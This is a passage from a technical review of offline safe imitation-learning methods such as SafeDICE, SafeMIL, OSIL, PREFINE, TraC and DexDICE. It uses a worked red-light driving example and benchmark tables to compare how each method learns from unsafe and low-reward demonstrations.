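| Late braking | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.057 |
| Early braking | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.134 |
| Driving through a red light | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0 |

For late braking, the calculation is $(0.10-0.06)/0.7$, or about 0.057. Brisk driving keeps its frequency because safe and unsafe drivers do it equally often. The red-light pair's frequency falls to zero because all of it comes from unsafe drivers.

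The policy then imitates the estimated safe distribution. Its loss is a KL divergence from that target, which can't fall below zero, so training can't lower the loss without limit as it can with a reversed cloning loss.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Like UNIQ, it uses a classifier to estimate the ratio of each pair's frequencies in the unsafe and unlabelled data.
2. It scores each pair by the logarithm of its estimated safe frequency divided by its frequency in the mixture. Late braking scores $\log(0.057/0.10)$, or −0.56.
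3. It learns a value for each state, so that an action leading towards low-scoring pairs loses weight too. This passes some of the blame for crossing on red back to the driver's decision to accelerate at amber.
4. It clones the unlabelled data with the resulting weights.

This depends on the share, which nobody knows in advance. If the designer guesses 10% when the true share is 30%, driving through the red light keeps a frequency of 0.0044, about three-quarters of its frequency in the mixture. If the guess is 50%, late braking disappears, although safe drivers sometimes do it, and the red-light pair gets a negative frequency, which has no logarithm. When Jang and colleagues tried a range of fixed shares on the walking task, they had to clip such values to keep training running, and the results varied widely.

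They set the share to the smallest ratio of mixture frequency to unsafe frequency of any pair. In the table that is $0.006/0.02=0.3$, the correct share. The rule works when at least one pair is common in unsafe behaviour and almost absent from safe behaviour. It also makes the method sensitive to a single number. If the classifier wrongly estimates one pair's ratio at 0.05, the algorithm subtracts only a sixth of what it should from every pair.

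Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated tasks. The cells for each policy give normalised return, then average cost.

| Task | Cost of the safe demonstrations | Clone of the mixture | SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 56 | 98 / 152 | 100 / 69 |
| Cartpole | 72 | 100 / 184 | 100 / 155 |
| Quadruped | 97 | 100 / 178 | 100 / 148 |
| Point, goals | 14 | 94 / 51 | 92 / 39 |
| Point, buttons | 12 | 89 / 98 | 71 / 71 |

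SafeDICE nearly matched the safe demonstrations on the walking task, where it had ten labelled unsafe trajectories. None of its runs there broke the cost limit, compared with 22% of the clone's. Elsewhere it removed only part of the danger, and 24% of its runs on the quadruped task and 30% on the button task still broke the limit.

It kept at least 98% of the clone's return on four tasks and 81% on the button task, where the safe demonstrations had a return of only 8, against 22 for the unsafe ones. Subtracting the unsafe share can recover the safe behaviour in the data but can't make that behaviour more successful.

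The formula also assumes the mixture contains only two kinds of behaviour. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object that real trajectories span a range of costs. Suppose 40% of drivers are safe, 30% run red lights, and 30% speed up at amber, which is less dangerous but still over the limit. If the labelled demonstrations show only the red-light runners, subtracting their share leaves a "safe" distribution in which 43% of drivers speed up at amber.

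On most tasks in the OSIL experiments, which used data with a range of costs, SafeDICE did little better than cloning all the data. Burnwal and colleagues suggest that the intermediate trajectories are the reason, but results from their own earlier work show that this explanation is incomplete.

### SafeMIL: comparing groups of recordings

That earlier work is *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025). It builds on multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of items called bags. A bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. An unsafe trip fits this description because it contains some risky steps among many harmless ones.

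SafeMIL's bags, however, hold pieces of many trajectories. In the main experiments, a bag contains 128 pieces of five or ten steps each. One bag comes from the unsafe demonstrations and another from the unlabelled data. A neural network gives each state-action pair a cost $\hat c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag $B$ with $K$ pieces is their average total cost:

$$\text{Score}(B)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t) .$$

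Training adjusts the network so that the unsafe bag scores higher than the other bag. This requires giving high costs to steps that are more common in the unsafe bag, because ordinary driving occurs in both bags and raising its cost raises both scores.

Large bags make the comparison more reliable. Suppose 5% of the pieces from unsafe trips show someone crossing on red, compared with 2% of the unlabelled pieces. If we draw one piece from each group, usually neither will show a crossing, but if we draw a bag of 128 from each, the unsafe bag will contain about six crossings and the unlabelled bag about three. On a task where a simulated swimmer must keep within a speed limit, larger bags led to safer policies, up to a point.

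SafeMIL then clones the unlabelled trajectories, giving each a weight of $\exp(-\hat C/0.5)$, where $\hat C$ is the trajectory's total estimated cost. A trajectory with an estimated cost of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.37, and one with a cost of 2 gets 0.02. SafeMIL therefore discounts whole trajectories, including their competent steps, even though it estimates which steps are dangerous.

Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each step by $1-\hat c(s,a)$, which keeps the harmless parts of an unsafe trajectory. On the two tasks they tested, the two versions did about equally well. This may be because partly discarding a trajectory loses little when the data already contain safe trajectories that do the task well. Keeping the good steps would matter more if nearly every successful trajectory were unsafe.

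The experiments used 50 labelled unsafe trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones from DSRL. In the table, a return of 1 matches a reference policy that learned from the true rewards and costs. The second number is the average cost minus that policy's cost, so a negative number means a lower cost.

| Task | Clone of unlabelled data | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 0.97 / 14.7 | 0.97 / 6.9 | 0.99 / 1.2 |
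| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.87 / 89.8 | 0.88 / 142.6 | 0.87 / 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 1.00 / 38.5 | 1.01 / 41.0 | 0.95 / 0.9 |
| Point, circling | 1.08 / 83.4 | 1.04 / 65.4 | 0.94 / 39.2 |
| Point, goals | 1.70 / 10.3 | 1.75 / 11.1 | 1.46 / 5.6 |
| Point, buttons | 1.02 / −10.7 | 1.08 / −11.1 | 0.95 / −10.3 |

SafeMIL kept between 86% and 102% of the clone's return. It was nearly as safe as the reference policy on two of the three speed-limit tasks but did less well in navigation. On the circling task, a simpler method that learns from comparisons between unsafe and unlabelled trajectories had an excess cost of only 4.8, with a slightly lower return of 0.88. The headline result, that SafeMIL is 3.7 times better than the best competing method, is the median of six ratios that range from 0.12 to about 30.

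The unlabelled data in these experiments came only from the safest and the most dangerous quarters of the trajectories, measured by cost. This excluded trajectories with intermediate costs, which SafeDICE assumes are absent, yet SafeDICE was no safer than plain cloning on the swimmer, ant and goal tasks. Something other than intermediate costs must have contributed to its poor results. One possibility is the variety in DSRL, which pools recordings from many policies, while Jang and colleagues recorded only two policies for each task.

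### OSIL: imitation under a cost constraint

OSIL also learns a cost for each state-action pair by comparing trajectories, but it uses the cost differently. Its cost model is trained to score unsafe trajectories higher than unlabelled ones, and to give similar internal representations to steps that occur close together in the same recording. The second objective led to safer policies on most tasks.

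OSIL then learns a value $Q_c(s,a)$, the total future cost to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy imitates all of the unlabelled data as closely as it can while keeping this expected cost within a limit $b$:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_c(s,\pi(s))\bigr]\le b .$$

The algorithm adds the expected cost to the cloning loss as a penalty, and raises the penalty's weight when the policy's actions have a higher expected cost than the recorded ones. On an open road, where no action is much more dangerous than another, the policy copies the drivers. At an amber light, the penalty shifts the policy from accelerating towards braking. The policy can therefore still learn from the rest of a trip in which the driver ran a red light.

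OSIL never sees a reward. It assumes that all its data have a high return, so that staying close to them keeps the return high. Burnwal and colleagues support this with a bound on the expected return $J(\pi)$:

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_{\text{data}})-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi)} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest gap between the value of an action and the average value of its state, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence in any state. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a divergence of only 0.01, it allows a loss of up to $20\epsilon$. It gives a reason to stay near successful data but says little about how much return a particular policy will keep.

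The experiments met the assumption by including only trajectories that had more than 50% of the total reward. If the data also contained drivers who crawled along empty roads, OSIL would imitate them, and its penalty would not discourage this because crawling has a low cost. Burnwal and colleagues call this dependence on high-return data a key limitation.

Across the same six DSRL tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times safer than the best competing method while keeping a competitive return. It was about as safe as a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. The estimated costs of whole trajectories followed the true costs closely on three tasks and only partly on the other three.

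The doubts are largest for tasks where a robot moves to goals or presses buttons. In these tasks, OSIL had a lower cost and a lower return with its learned costs than with the true costs, probably because the cost model also assigned costs to some harmless steps. Comparing demonstrations can lead to this error when the unsafe ones are more successful than the rest. In the button data, the unsafe trajectories had an average return of 31, against 27 for the unlabelled ones. For example, if drivers who run red lights also drive faster on clear roads, a cost model can lower its loss by treating all fast driving as dangerous.

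### Avoidance at the decisive steps

A more targeted approach is to learn from failures mainly where they differ from successful behaviour. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026), a dissertation on learning from students and clinicians, does this with a method called CCHAL, which applies two tests to each decision.

CCHAL estimates how much each decision contributed to the outcome. It starts from a quality rank between 0 and 1 for each trajectory and assumes that this rank is the average of the unknown contributions of the individual decisions. It also assumes that similar actions in similar situations make similar contributions. If late braking appears in many low-ranked trips and few high-ranked ones, it gets a low estimated contribution wherever it occurs.

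For each situation, CCHAL checks whether successful people would have chosen differently from those who failed. It finds the most similar situations in successful and failed trajectories and compares what people did in them. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, and scales it to run from 0 to 1. If successful drivers brake 90% of the time at a certain amber light and unsuccessful drivers brake 20% of the time, the score is about 0.40. The score is 0 on an open road where both groups keep driving.

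CCHAL combines the two answers into a weight for each decision. Its policy imitates only successful trajectories. Failed trajectories serve as contrasts for learning a reward function, and they have the most influence where they differ from successful ones. Competent driving in a failed trip therefore does no harm, but the policy doesn't copy it either.

Islam tested CCHAL on hospital records from three sources and on data from a tutoring program. CCHAL beat the other methods on every measure in three of the four datasets and roughly matched the best of them on part of the fourth. The measures cover only how well a policy predicts the decisions people made, so the results don't show whether patients or students would do better under the policy, or how much return it keeps.

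In the dissertation's tests of HALIDE, the method from which CCHAL developed, weighting the students improved predictions of their choices in later semesters. The score combines precision and recall. A learner trained on only the strongest students scored 0.742. A version of HALIDE that added weaker students with equal weight scored 0.716, and one that weighted all students by how much they had learned scored 0.782. However, HALIDE gives every decision in a trajectory the same weight, so the gain came from ranking whole trajectories.

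### PREFINE: correcting a capable policy

The methods described so far learn a safe policy from scratch. In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that already does the task well and try to remove its dangerous behaviour. They clone this reference policy from high-reward trajectories regardless of cost, then fine-tune it with 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones.

PREFINE adapts direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Recordings rarely show a safe and an unsafe action in exactly the same state, so PREFINE makes up the missing half of each pair. In a state from a safe trajectory, the recorded action is the better one, $a^+$, and the current policy supplies the worse one, $a^-$. In a state from an unsafe trajectory, the recorded action is the worse one and the policy supplies the better one. Training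 then increases

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)} ,$$

which grows as the policy favours the better action more than the reference policy did. An extra cloning term keeps the safe recorded actions likely.

This procedure treats every step of an unsafe trip as unsafe. If the red-light driver was cruising sensibly at a step where the current policy would have swerved, training favours the swerve. Similar states in the safe trajectories counteract this, and Verma and colleagues report about 70% overlap between the safe and unsafe sets. But the error is still common. On a task with a simulated cheetah, about 70% of the comparisons had contradictory safety labels at the start of training and 62% did later on. On a walking task, the figure fell from 54% to 38%.

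The cloning term is therefore needed to preserve the return. Without it, the cost fell further, but the return dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps. Avoidance without an anchor also damaged good behaviour in the earlier experiments.

The table averages Verma and colleagues' results over 12 DSRL tasks, using normalised scores with a cost limit of 1.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Tasks over the limit |
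|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 12 |
| Clone of the safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 2 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 1 |

PREFINE made a dangerous policy safe on 11 of the 12 tasks and kept about 74% of its reward. The share kept ranged from 100% for a simulated ant to 43% for a ball that must run within limits. Verma and colleagues say this maintains expert-level performance, which overstates the result, since about a quarter of the reward was lost. The average cost was only about a third of the limit, so the policy may have lost some of that reward by being safer than the designer required.

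### When the danger lies in a combination of steps

In these benchmarks, each step has its own cost, such as 1 for touching a hazard. Real danger can come from a combination of steps that are harmless on their own. When a driver weaves through traffic, for example, each lane change may be legal and well executed.

Suppose safe drivers change lanes twice per trip and weaving drivers 12 times, on trips of equal length. If 30% of the unlabelled trips involve weaving, those trips average $0.7\times2+0.3\times12=5$ lane changes overall. Given the correct 30% share, SafeDICE's formula recovers the safe rate of $(5-0.3\times12)/0.7=2$.

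SafeDICE has to estimate the share, though, and every action here is one that other drivers also take, not just weaving drivers. If lane changes have the smallest ratio of any pair, SafeDICE sets the share to $5/12$. Subtracting that share of 12 from 5 leaves zero, so the learned policy would almost never change lanes, even behind a broken-down lorry.

A cost model has a different problem when no single step is at fault. Suppose SafeMIL gives each lane change a cost of 0.1, so that a safe trip totals 0.2 and a weaving trip totals 1.2. If it weights individual steps, each lane change keeps 90% of its weight, and the policy still makes about 4.5 lane changes per trip. If it weights whole trips, a weaving trip counts about a seventh as much as a safe one, and the average falls to about 2.5 lane changes. Discarding whole trajectories wastes good steps, but it works better in such cases.

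Even then, a policy that sees only the present moment could make its two or three lane changes in quick succession. The designer can fix this by adding the missing history to the state, such as the time since the last lane change. A second change within three seconds then becomes a distinct state-action pair, which any of these methods could learn to avoid. But the designer must know in advance which parts of the history matter.

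### When the bad outcome was bad luck

A driver who crosses on green can still be hit by someone running a red light. If the cost function counts every collision, the trip is classed as unsafe, even though the driver did nothing that a learner should avoid.

Comparing many trajectories gives some protection, since crossing on green is also common on safe trips. In the closest available test, Burnwal and colleagues replaced 20% of OSIL's unsafe demonstrations with random unlabelled ones. OSIL still did better on that task than the methods it was compared with, although its results worsened as the proportion rose to 50%. Blameless collisions on real roads are less random than this. They happen more often at busy junctions, so a cost model could learn to avoid those junctions altogether.

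Avoidable harm can also be mistaken for bad luck. On the cartpole task, where a cart must swing a pole upright while staying within bounds, SafeDICE broke the cost limit in 34% of runs, and its cost in the worst tenth of runs was no better than the clone's. Jang and colleagues explain that some random starting positions make violations unavoidable. But a method that learned from the true rewards and costs broke the limit in only 6% of runs, and its cost in the worst tenth was less than half of SafeDICE's. Most of SafeDICE's violations must therefore have been avoidable.

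One way to judge whether an action caused a bad outcome is to compare people who started at similar risk. CCHAL contrasts patients who were already at high risk only with each other, and does the same for those at low risk. Otherwise, treatments that doctors give mainly to very sick patients would look harmful. The comparison can correct only for recorded differences between patients.

A simulator allows a more direct check. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a method that restarts the policy from successive points in a robot's failed attempt. If the policy succeeds six times out of eight from one point and never from the next, the decisive error probably lies between them. The method then imitates only the successful continuations and uses the failed ones to learn how situations develop.

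The paper warns that eight failed attempts don't prove that a state is a dead-end, meaning that a bad outcome follows whatever the policy does next. If the policy has a 10% chance of recovering, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time. A more skilful policy might recover easily from the same state, so the test can misclassify it as a dead-end when the policy only lacks skill.

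## Treating low-reward safe demonstrations as examples to avoid

Any method that imitates all safe behaviour, as OSIL does, also copies drivers who go very slowly on empty roads. In the four-trip example, a policy cloned from the three safe trips copies the slow car and the parked car as closely as the quick one.

One remedy is to put slow, safe trips in the same class as dangerous ones and train the policy to avoid both. A driver who waits at a green light is also making a mistake, and a policy that learns to avoid the mistake should move off sooner. Some evidence from tasks with no safety cost supports this. ContraDICE, for instance, scored 15 points higher when it also learned to avoid clumsy behaviour. It is harder to establish whether learning to avoid clumsy behaviour still helps when the class to avoid also contains dangerous behaviour.

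### The online forerunner

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) combined the two kinds of failure in a method called SIM. It learns online, generating new trajectories in a simulator and sorting them during training. A trajectory is good if its cost is within the limit and its return reaches a threshold $R_G$, and bad if its cost exceeds the limit or its return falls below a lower threshold $R_B$. Safe trajectories with returns between the two thresholds belong to neither group.

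The upper threshold is the average return of the policy SIM starts from. The lower threshold is the average return of the latest batch minus one standard deviation, up to a cap, so it rises as the policy improves. If the latest batch averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, a safe trajectory with a return of 6 counts as bad, although it might not have earlier in training.

On six Safety-Gym tasks, SIM stayed within the cost limit and had the highest return of the methods that did so. It did worse when the researchers removed either the good or the bad trajectories, on both tasks where they tried this. They also tested SIM on two pushing tasks without a cost limit, where only a low return could make a trajectory bad, and it improved on the policy it started from. But SIM was also imitating good trajectories, so this result doesn't show how much avoiding the bad ones contributed.

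The theory behind SIM covers only some of the trajectories that SIM defines as "bad". Hoang and colleagues prove that if a safe starting policy stops producing trajectories with both a below-average return and a cost over the limit, it stays within the limit and loses no expected return. None of the four example trips meets both conditions. The red-light trip has the highest return, and the slow and parked cars have no cost.

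Outside that case, avoidance can make a policy more dangerous. The clone of all four trips has an average return of 56.25 and an average cost of 1.5. If it stops parking and divides that probability equally among the other trips, its return rises to 75. Its cost also rises, to 2, because it now runs the red light on a third of its trips. Avoiding safe behaviour shifts probability to all other behaviour, including dangerous behaviour unless training also suppresses it.

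They also show that learning from bad trajectories alone does not always improve the return. In their example, three routes have returns of 2, 3 and 8, and the starting policy takes them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, for an average of 5.8. Only the first route is bad. A policy that takes the second route 80% of the time and the third 20% of the time avoids the bad route but averages only 4.

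### How TraC sorts and weights the recordings

TraC, the method of Gong and colleagues, applies the same idea to a fixed set of recordings. It prepares the data in four steps:

1. It uses the cost limit to split the trajectories into safe and unsafe.
2. It ranks the safe ones by return and labels the top $x$% desirable.
3. It labels the bottom $y$% of the safe ones undesirable, together with all the unsafe ones, and leaves out any safe ones in between.
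4. It gives each trajectory a weight.

The weights depend on the normalised return $g$, which runs from 0 for the lowest return in the data to 1 for the highest:

$$w=\begin{cases}\delta+(1-\delta)\,g & \text{desirable}\\ \delta+(1-\delta)(1-g) & \text{undesirable but safe}\\ 1 & \text{unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

The parameter $\delta$ is the lowest possible weight, 0.5 in the description of the method. In the four-trip example, suppose the designer labels the best of the three safe trips desirable and the other two undesirable.

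| Trip | Return | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and safe | 90 | Desirable | 0.95 |
| Slow and safe | 35 | Undesirable | 0.825 |
| Parked throughout | 0 | Undesirable | 1 |
| Quick, through a red light | 100 | Undesirable | 1 |

The parked car counts exactly as much as the car that ran the red light, and the slow car counts almost as much. (The settings listed for the experiments put $\delta$ at 0.7, which would raise the slow car's weight to about 0.9.)

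### How TraC trains the policy

TraC first clones all the data to get a reference policy. It then scores each trajectory by how much more likely the new policy makes the recorded actions than the reference policy does:

$$\psi(\tau)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(\psi)=1/(1+e^{-\psi})$, turns the score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable.

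Suppose a trajectory has 100 steps, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and there is no discounting. If the new policy makes every recorded action 10% more likely than the reference policy does, the score is 0.95 and the probability is 0.72. If it makes every recorded action 10% less likely, the score is −1.05 and the probability is 0.26.

Training then minimises an ordinary classification loss:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda_d\,w\,y\log\sigma(\psi)+\lambda_u\,w\,(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(\psi))\bigr] ,$$

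where $y$ is 1 for a desirable trajectory and 0 for an undesirable one, and $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_u$ set the importance of the two classes. There is no separate classifier. The policy can only lower the loss by making desirable trajectories more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

This loss keeps training from pushing a probability down without end. The term for undesirable trajectories can't fall below zero, and its gradient with respect to the score is proportional to $\sigma(\psi)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.05 when the score reaches −3.

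However, every step in a trajectory gets the same push, apart from discounting. Suppose the quick driver and the slow driver both stop at a red light. The quick trip makes stopping more likely, with a weight of 0.95, and the slow trip makes it less likely, with a weight of 0.825. If the two classes are equally important, the two pushes nearly cancel. The policy can still learn to stop, because the third driver's trip makes driving through less likely, but it learns very little about stopping from the quick driver, who did everything right.

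### The settings behind the results

The table compares TraC with a policy cloned from the safe trajectories on two of DSRL's three task groups. Each result gives normalised reward, then normalised cost.

| Tasks | Clone of safe data | TraC | $x$ and $y$ in TraC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.92 | 50% and 50% |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 50% and 0% |

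TraC had a higher reward in both groups. On Bullet-Safety-Gym it also had a lower cost, and none of its policies there exceeded the limit.

Where the last column shows $y$ at 0%, the undesirable class contains no low-reward safe trajectories, so TraC imitates the better half of the safe data and avoids only the unsafe data. Gong and colleagues also set $y$ to 0% on the driving tasks, where TraC's gain was largest (a reward of 0.53, against 0.18 for the clone). The results on 17 of the 38 tasks, including the driving tasks, therefore do not come from avoiding low-reward safe behaviour.

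TraC had a higher reward than the clone on 16 of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but its average cost was also higher. Each method exceeded the cost limit on four tasks. On one of these, where a simulated swimmer must keep within a speed limit, TraC's cost was 3.21 and the clone's was 1.07.

Even the gain in reward may not come from avoiding slow trajectories. The clone imitated all the safe trajectories, while TraC imitated only the better half, and that difference alone could have raised the reward. A fair test would run TraC on the same 21 tasks with $y$ at 0% and at 50% and change nothing else, but the main results don't include this comparison.

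### What the ablations show

In an ablation on three tasks, Gong and colleagues trained TraC on only one class of trajectories at a time to see what each contributed. Training on the undesirable trajectories alone usually produced a very low reward. On a task where a simulated ant must circle within boundaries, it also produced a very high cost.

Training on the desirable trajectories alone produced a high reward and a fairly low cost, and training on both classes worked best, so avoidance helped. But this ablation removes the whole undesirable class, so the benefit could have come entirely from the unsafe trajectories.

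The more relevant ablation varied $y$ on two tasks. On the ant task, the reward barely changed, and the cost was lowest when $y$ was 0%. On a driving task with a medium road and average traffic, reward and cost both fell as $y$ rose. The lower cost is welcome, but a designer would want avoiding slow trips to raise the reward. Gong and colleagues conclude only that TraC is fairly robust to the choice of $x$ and $y$.

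The way TraC balances its classes may explain the result with the ant. It chooses $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_u$ so that they add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\frac{\lambda_d N_d}{\lambda_u N_u}=\eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is a number that the designer picks, $N_d$ counts the desirable trajectories and $N_u$ counts the undesirable ones. If there are 100 unsafe trajectories and the designer adds 100 slow ones, $N_u$ doubles, and each unsafe trajectory has half as much influence relative to the desirable ones. Learning to avoid slowness therefore comes at the expense of learning to avoid danger. This can't be the whole story, though, because in the driving task the cost fell.

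In another ablation, skipping the initial cloning that gives TraC its starting policy reduced the average reward on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised the cost from 0.52 to 2.71.

### A parameter that seems to run backwards

By definition, a higher $\eta$ makes the desirable class more important. With one desirable trip and three undesirable ones, $\lambda_d$ is 0.43 when $\eta$ is 0.25 and 0.86 when $\eta$ is 2.

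The paper's discussion states the opposite. The reward fell as $\eta$ rose, for example from 0.21 to 0.14 on a task where a simulated car pushes a box, and Gong and colleagues say this is because a higher $\eta$ reduces the weight on desirable trajectories. They adapted the rule from KTO, a method for training language models on answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. *SLIME* (2026) also attaches $\lambda_D$ to the desirable examples when it describes KTO, so a difference in notation doesn't explain the contradiction.

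Either the explanation is wrong or the experiments used the inverse of the published ratio. If the definition is right, the car did better when training put more weight on avoidance, and half of its safe trajectories were in the class to be avoided. If the explanation is right, the car did better when training put more weight on imitation. A designer would have to check the code before using this result to choose a setting.

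### Can different weights fix the problem?

One objection to using a single undesirable class is that it treats a parked car much like a car that runs a red light, although only the second could kill someone. A defender of TraC can reply that the designer is free to choose different weights.

TraC's parameter for this, $\delta$, doesn't help much. Lowering it to zero reduces the slow trip's weight to 0.65, but the parked car still has a weight of 1. The designer would have to add a separate multiplier, for example by counting every unsafe trip ten times. That would prioritise avoiding unsafe trips, but training would still make every action on the slow trip less likely, including stopping at the red light. Reducing the weight of slow trips towards zero would remove this side effect, but the method would then no longer avoid them.

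Low-reward behaviour is also harder to cover with examples. Burnwal and colleagues point out that a robot can fail to reach its goal by standing still, moving back and forth, going in circles or heading in any wrong direction. To learn to avoid all of these, it needs examples of each. When they added low-reward trajectories to the unsafe demonstrations on two navigation tasks, none of the methods they tested, including OSIL, learned a safe policy. They say this was because the small set of bad examples no longer contained enough dangerous behaviour.

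Those methods had a harder task than TraC because they were given no rewards or costs and only a limited number of bad examples. TraC is given the return and cost of every trajectory, and its bad examples include every unsafe one. The experiment is therefore less relevant to TraC than to designers who can label only a few recordings, who would do better to label unsafe ones.

### Keeping slowness and danger apart

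Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, who also developed TraC, later separated the two kinds of failure. Their method PreSa, described in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), uses two forms of feedback on short segments of behaviour: comparisons of which of two segments does the task better, and labels marking each segment as safe or unsafe. A slow segment can therefore lose a comparison without being labelled unsafe. The policy learns to favour the better segments, subject to the constraint that it separates safe from unsafe segments reliably enough.

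They compared PreSa with a version that merges the two forms of feedback by labelling a segment good only if it is both safe and better than its paired segment, and bad otherwise. The table gives normalised reward, then cost.

| Tasks | Single bad class | PreSa |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (10 tasks) | 0.10 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.78 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (4 tasks) | 0.06 / 1.70 | 0.28 / 0.29 |
| MetaDrive (3 tasks) | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.44 |

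The merged version earned almost no reward on two of the three groups. This is evidence against using a single class, but TraC has a more sensible way of sorting safe data. Labels based on pairs can mark a safe segment with a return of 88 as bad because its partner earned 90, and mark one with a return of 5 as good because its partner earned nothing. TraC would avoid this mistake because it ranks all the safe trajectories together.

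They also collected feedback from people on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. PreSa's behaviour was safe 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a policy trained on a single overall preference, and human evaluators also preferred how PreSa did the tasks. The evidence is thin, since the evaluators saw only ten trajectories per method for each of three training runs. The two policies also came from different algorithms, and PreSa was trained on more feedback.

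A simpler method separates safety from return by filtering for safety first. Haroon and Fleming select trajectories that appear safe, optionally keep only the half with the highest returns, and clone those. Their method drops slow trajectories instead of training the policy to avoid them, so it never makes a permitted action less likely merely because a slow driver took it.

This is safe only if the safety filter works well. On a task where a simulated one-legged robot must hop within a speed limit, many unsafe trajectories passed the filter, and keeping the half with the highest returns raised the average cost to 82, against a limit of 20. Haroon and Fleming therefore select for return only when a statistical test on 200 labelled trajectories indicates that at most a quarter of the selection is unsafe. Four of their 15 tasks passed, and on those the cost stayed within the limit, but the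 reward hardly changed. A gentler version, which samples high-return trajectories more often, raised the return of a simulated cheetah from 2,104 to 2,271 with almost no increase in cost.

Other methods grade trajectories instead of sorting them into classes. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a weighting that gives trajectories less influence the further their cost exceeds the limit, and more influence if they combine a high return with a cost within or near the limit.

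*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the division strict. Its method generates whole trajectories, and its target distribution has three factors:

$$p^*(\tau)\ \propto\ p_{\text{data}}(\tau)\cdot\mathbb{I}[C(\tau)\le\kappa]\cdot e^{\lambda R(\tau)} .$$

The first factor keeps the trajectories close to the recordings. The second is 1 if the cost is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. The third favours high returns, with a strength $\lambda$ that the designer chooses.

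If the four trips are equally common in the data, the cost limit is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, then the quick and safe trip gets a probability of 93%, the slow trip 6% and the parked car 1%. The red-light trip gets zero, however high its return. The slow trip is unlikely only because a better safe trip is available. On a foggy day, when every quick trip in the data exceeds the cost limit, almost all of the probability would go to driving slowly.

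## Using low-reward safe demonstrations to mark out what is permitted

A slow, safe trip shows a range of actions that did no harm, but it also shows how fast one driver chose to go, which a designer may not want to copy. Instead of imitating or avoiding the trip, a learner can treat it only as evidence of which actions are permitted, and learn from someone else which of them to choose.

DexDICE, the method of Seo and colleagues, works this way. It learns from a small set of safe demonstrations, which may be slow, and a small set of high-return demonstrations, which may be dangerous. A larger unlabelled set shows how one situation leads to another. The learner gets no rewards or costs. If $d_S$ and $d_P$ are the visitation distributions of the safe and the high-return demonstrators, DexDICE looks for the distribution $d$ that solves

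$$\min_d\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{supp}(d)\subseteq\mathrm{supp}(d_S) .$$

The agent imitates the high-return demonstrator as closely as possible, but takes only actions that the safe demonstrator also took in the same state. It doesn't matter how often the safe demonstrator took them.

### Matching a distribution or staying inside a support

The obvious alternative is to stay close to both demonstrators. DemoDICE, an earlier imitation method, learns from good demonstrations while a KL penalty holds the policy near a larger set of imperfect ones. For comparison, Seo and colleagues adapted it so that the penalty holds the policy near the safe demonstrations instead:

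$$\min_d\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_P)+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_S) .$$

Suppose a road has a single state and three possible speeds. The table compares the two objectives, with $\alpha=1$ for the first.

| Speed | High-return driver | Safe driver | Matching both equally | Staying inside the safe support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.125 |
| Medium | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.875 |
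| Fast | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy matches both drivers equally, the probability of each speed is proportional to the square root of the product of the two drivers' probabilities. That gives 0.212 for slow, 0.187 for medium and 0 for fast, which scale to 53%, 47% and 0%. The support constraint instead removes fast driving from the high-return driver's probabilities and divides the remaining 0.05 for slow and 0.35 for medium by 0.40, which gives 12.5% and 87.5%. Neither policy ever drives fast, but the one that matches both drivers drives slowly more than half the time, only because the safe driver did.

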